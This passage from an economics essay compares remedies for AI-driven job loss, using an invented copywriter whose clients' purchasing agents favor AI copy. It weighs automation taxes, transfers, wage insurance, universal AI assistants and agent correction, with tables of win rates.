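The basic-income advocate Scott Santens accepts the case for an automation tax but disputes the model's conclusion about basic income. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (2026), he proposes letting companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay.

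A tax could also steer research toward tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Korinek and Lockwood cite Korinek and Stiglitz, who support such steering when redistribution is costly but find that it stops being effective once labor has lost most of its value.

### Do transfers restore standing?

Transfers restore people's standing as customers, since shops and their agents will deal with anyone who can pay. But transfers give clients no reason to consider the copywriter's proposals. She could still join a boycott, but she couldn't strike because she would have no work to withhold.

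Wage insurance does more for standing because it pays only people who take a new job. Public jobs would also keep people in work. Korinek and Lockwood cite research showing that governments should make transfers conditional on work only if work benefits people in ways they don't fully consider. Standing might be such a benefit, but a job that exists only to justify a payment may not provide much standing.

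*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that labor unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. People would get income from the program and could also organize through it, which could give displaced workers a collective voice. However, a union's bargaining power has usually come from its members doing work that employers need.

### When a remedy meets the wrong cause

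In the invented copywriter example, the AI service charges $20, the copywriter charges $60, and the retailer's agent has a bias of 0.8. The choice formula gives the AI a 94% chance of winning. The table shows what each remedy does if the service passes the whole tax on to the retailer.

| Remedy | AI's chance of winning | Jobs the copywriter wins out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6 |
| Remove all bias | 88% | 12 |
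| $20 tax on the AI text | 86% | 14 |
| $40 tax on the AI text | 69% | 31 |
| Remove all bias and add a $20 tax | 73% | 27 |
| Remove all bias and add a $40 tax | 50% | 50 |

A regulator who blamed only bias could remove all of it from the agent and still see the AI win 88% of the jobs. The $20 tax helps the copywriter slightly more than removing the bias does, because the bias is worth only $16. With the $40 tax, the prices are equal, so bias alone explains why the AI still wins 69% of the jobs.

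These taxes are far higher than any proposed in Congress. The bill's 3% rate would add 60 cents to the $20 text and win the copywriter about one more job in 600. The $40 tax would triple the price the retailer pays for AI copy. Across 100 jobs, the retailer would pay about $3,800 more, the government would collect about $2,800, and the copywriter's sales would rise by about $1,500. The government could instead pay her the $1,500 directly and leave AI copy untaxed, but that would give her only income, not standing.

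A tax is also a poor remedy for bias. Suppose both sellers charge $60, so the AI wins 69% of the time because of bias alone. A $16 tax would give the human seller an even chance with this agent. But under the same tax, an impartial agent at another shop would pick the AI only 31% of the time. The tax would also barely affect the rival who had a model write his proposal, since the tokens in a proposal cost very little. Faivre and Cen likewise doubt that taxes suit harms such as discrimination.

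### AI assistants for everyone

The copywriter can cancel the agent's bias toward machine prose by having a free AI assistant write the proposals. If $12 of the agent's $16 bias comes from prose, this cuts the competing AI's chance of winning from 94% to 90%. If the whole bias comes from prose, the competing AI still wins 88% of the time because its copy is $40 cheaper.

The assistant could also help her write the product descriptions. If it made her three times as fast, she could charge $20 and earn as much per hour as before, though clients would need fewer copywriters unless they bought more copy. An assistant can make a person's output cheaper, but it can't make their labor cheaper than AI, so the AI service can undercut her again once a model can also do her remaining share of the work.

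### Matching remedies to causes

The table also covers unequal AI assistance and the cost of dealing with people.

| Remedy | AI-favoring bias | Labor substitution | Unequal AI assistance | Cost of dealing with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the agent | Removes it | No effect | Helps only where a biased agent rewards certain tools | No effect |
| AI assistants for everyone | Cancel a bias toward machine prose, but not toward machine sellers | Make people faster, but AI alone may still be cheaper | Close the gap if everyone gets and uses equally good ones | Reduce it by answering questions and sending invoices |
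| Retraining and wage insurance | The next employer's agent may be biased too | Help while other work remains | Training helps if it teaches people to use the tools | Little effect |
| Cash transfers | Replace income only | Replace income only | Can pay for better tools | Replace income only |
| Shared ownership of AI | Adds income only | Gives people part of the gains | Adds income only | Adds income only |
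| Tax on business use of AI | Offsets a bias toward machine sellers, but distorts impartial choices | Narrows the price gap if the rate is high enough | Can widen the gap by making tools more expensive | Offsets it in the price, but the buyer still bears it |
| Limits on automation | No effect on how agents judge offers | Delay it | Little effect | No effect |

### Choosing in a mixed case

When a decline has several causes, the investigator should estimate each one's effect in dollars, treat the largest first, and then measure again. Dollars work better than lost jobs because the number of jobs attributed to each cause depends on the order in which the causes are counted.

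In the copywriter's case, the price gap is $40 and the bias is $16, so substitution is the first problem to address. If the AI service charged $50 instead of $20, the gap would be only $10 and the bias would be the first to address. She would then get 16 more jobs in 100 if the agent were corrected, compared with 10 more if the price gap were closed.

A government can treat substitution first without closing the price gap. It may decide that cheap copy is worth having and support the copywriter's income instead.

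The second measurement matters because each remedy changes what the next one can achieve. If a tax closes the $40 gap, correcting the agent returns 19 jobs in 100 instead of 6. If the AI service cuts its price to $10 and nobody taxes it, the correction returns only 4.
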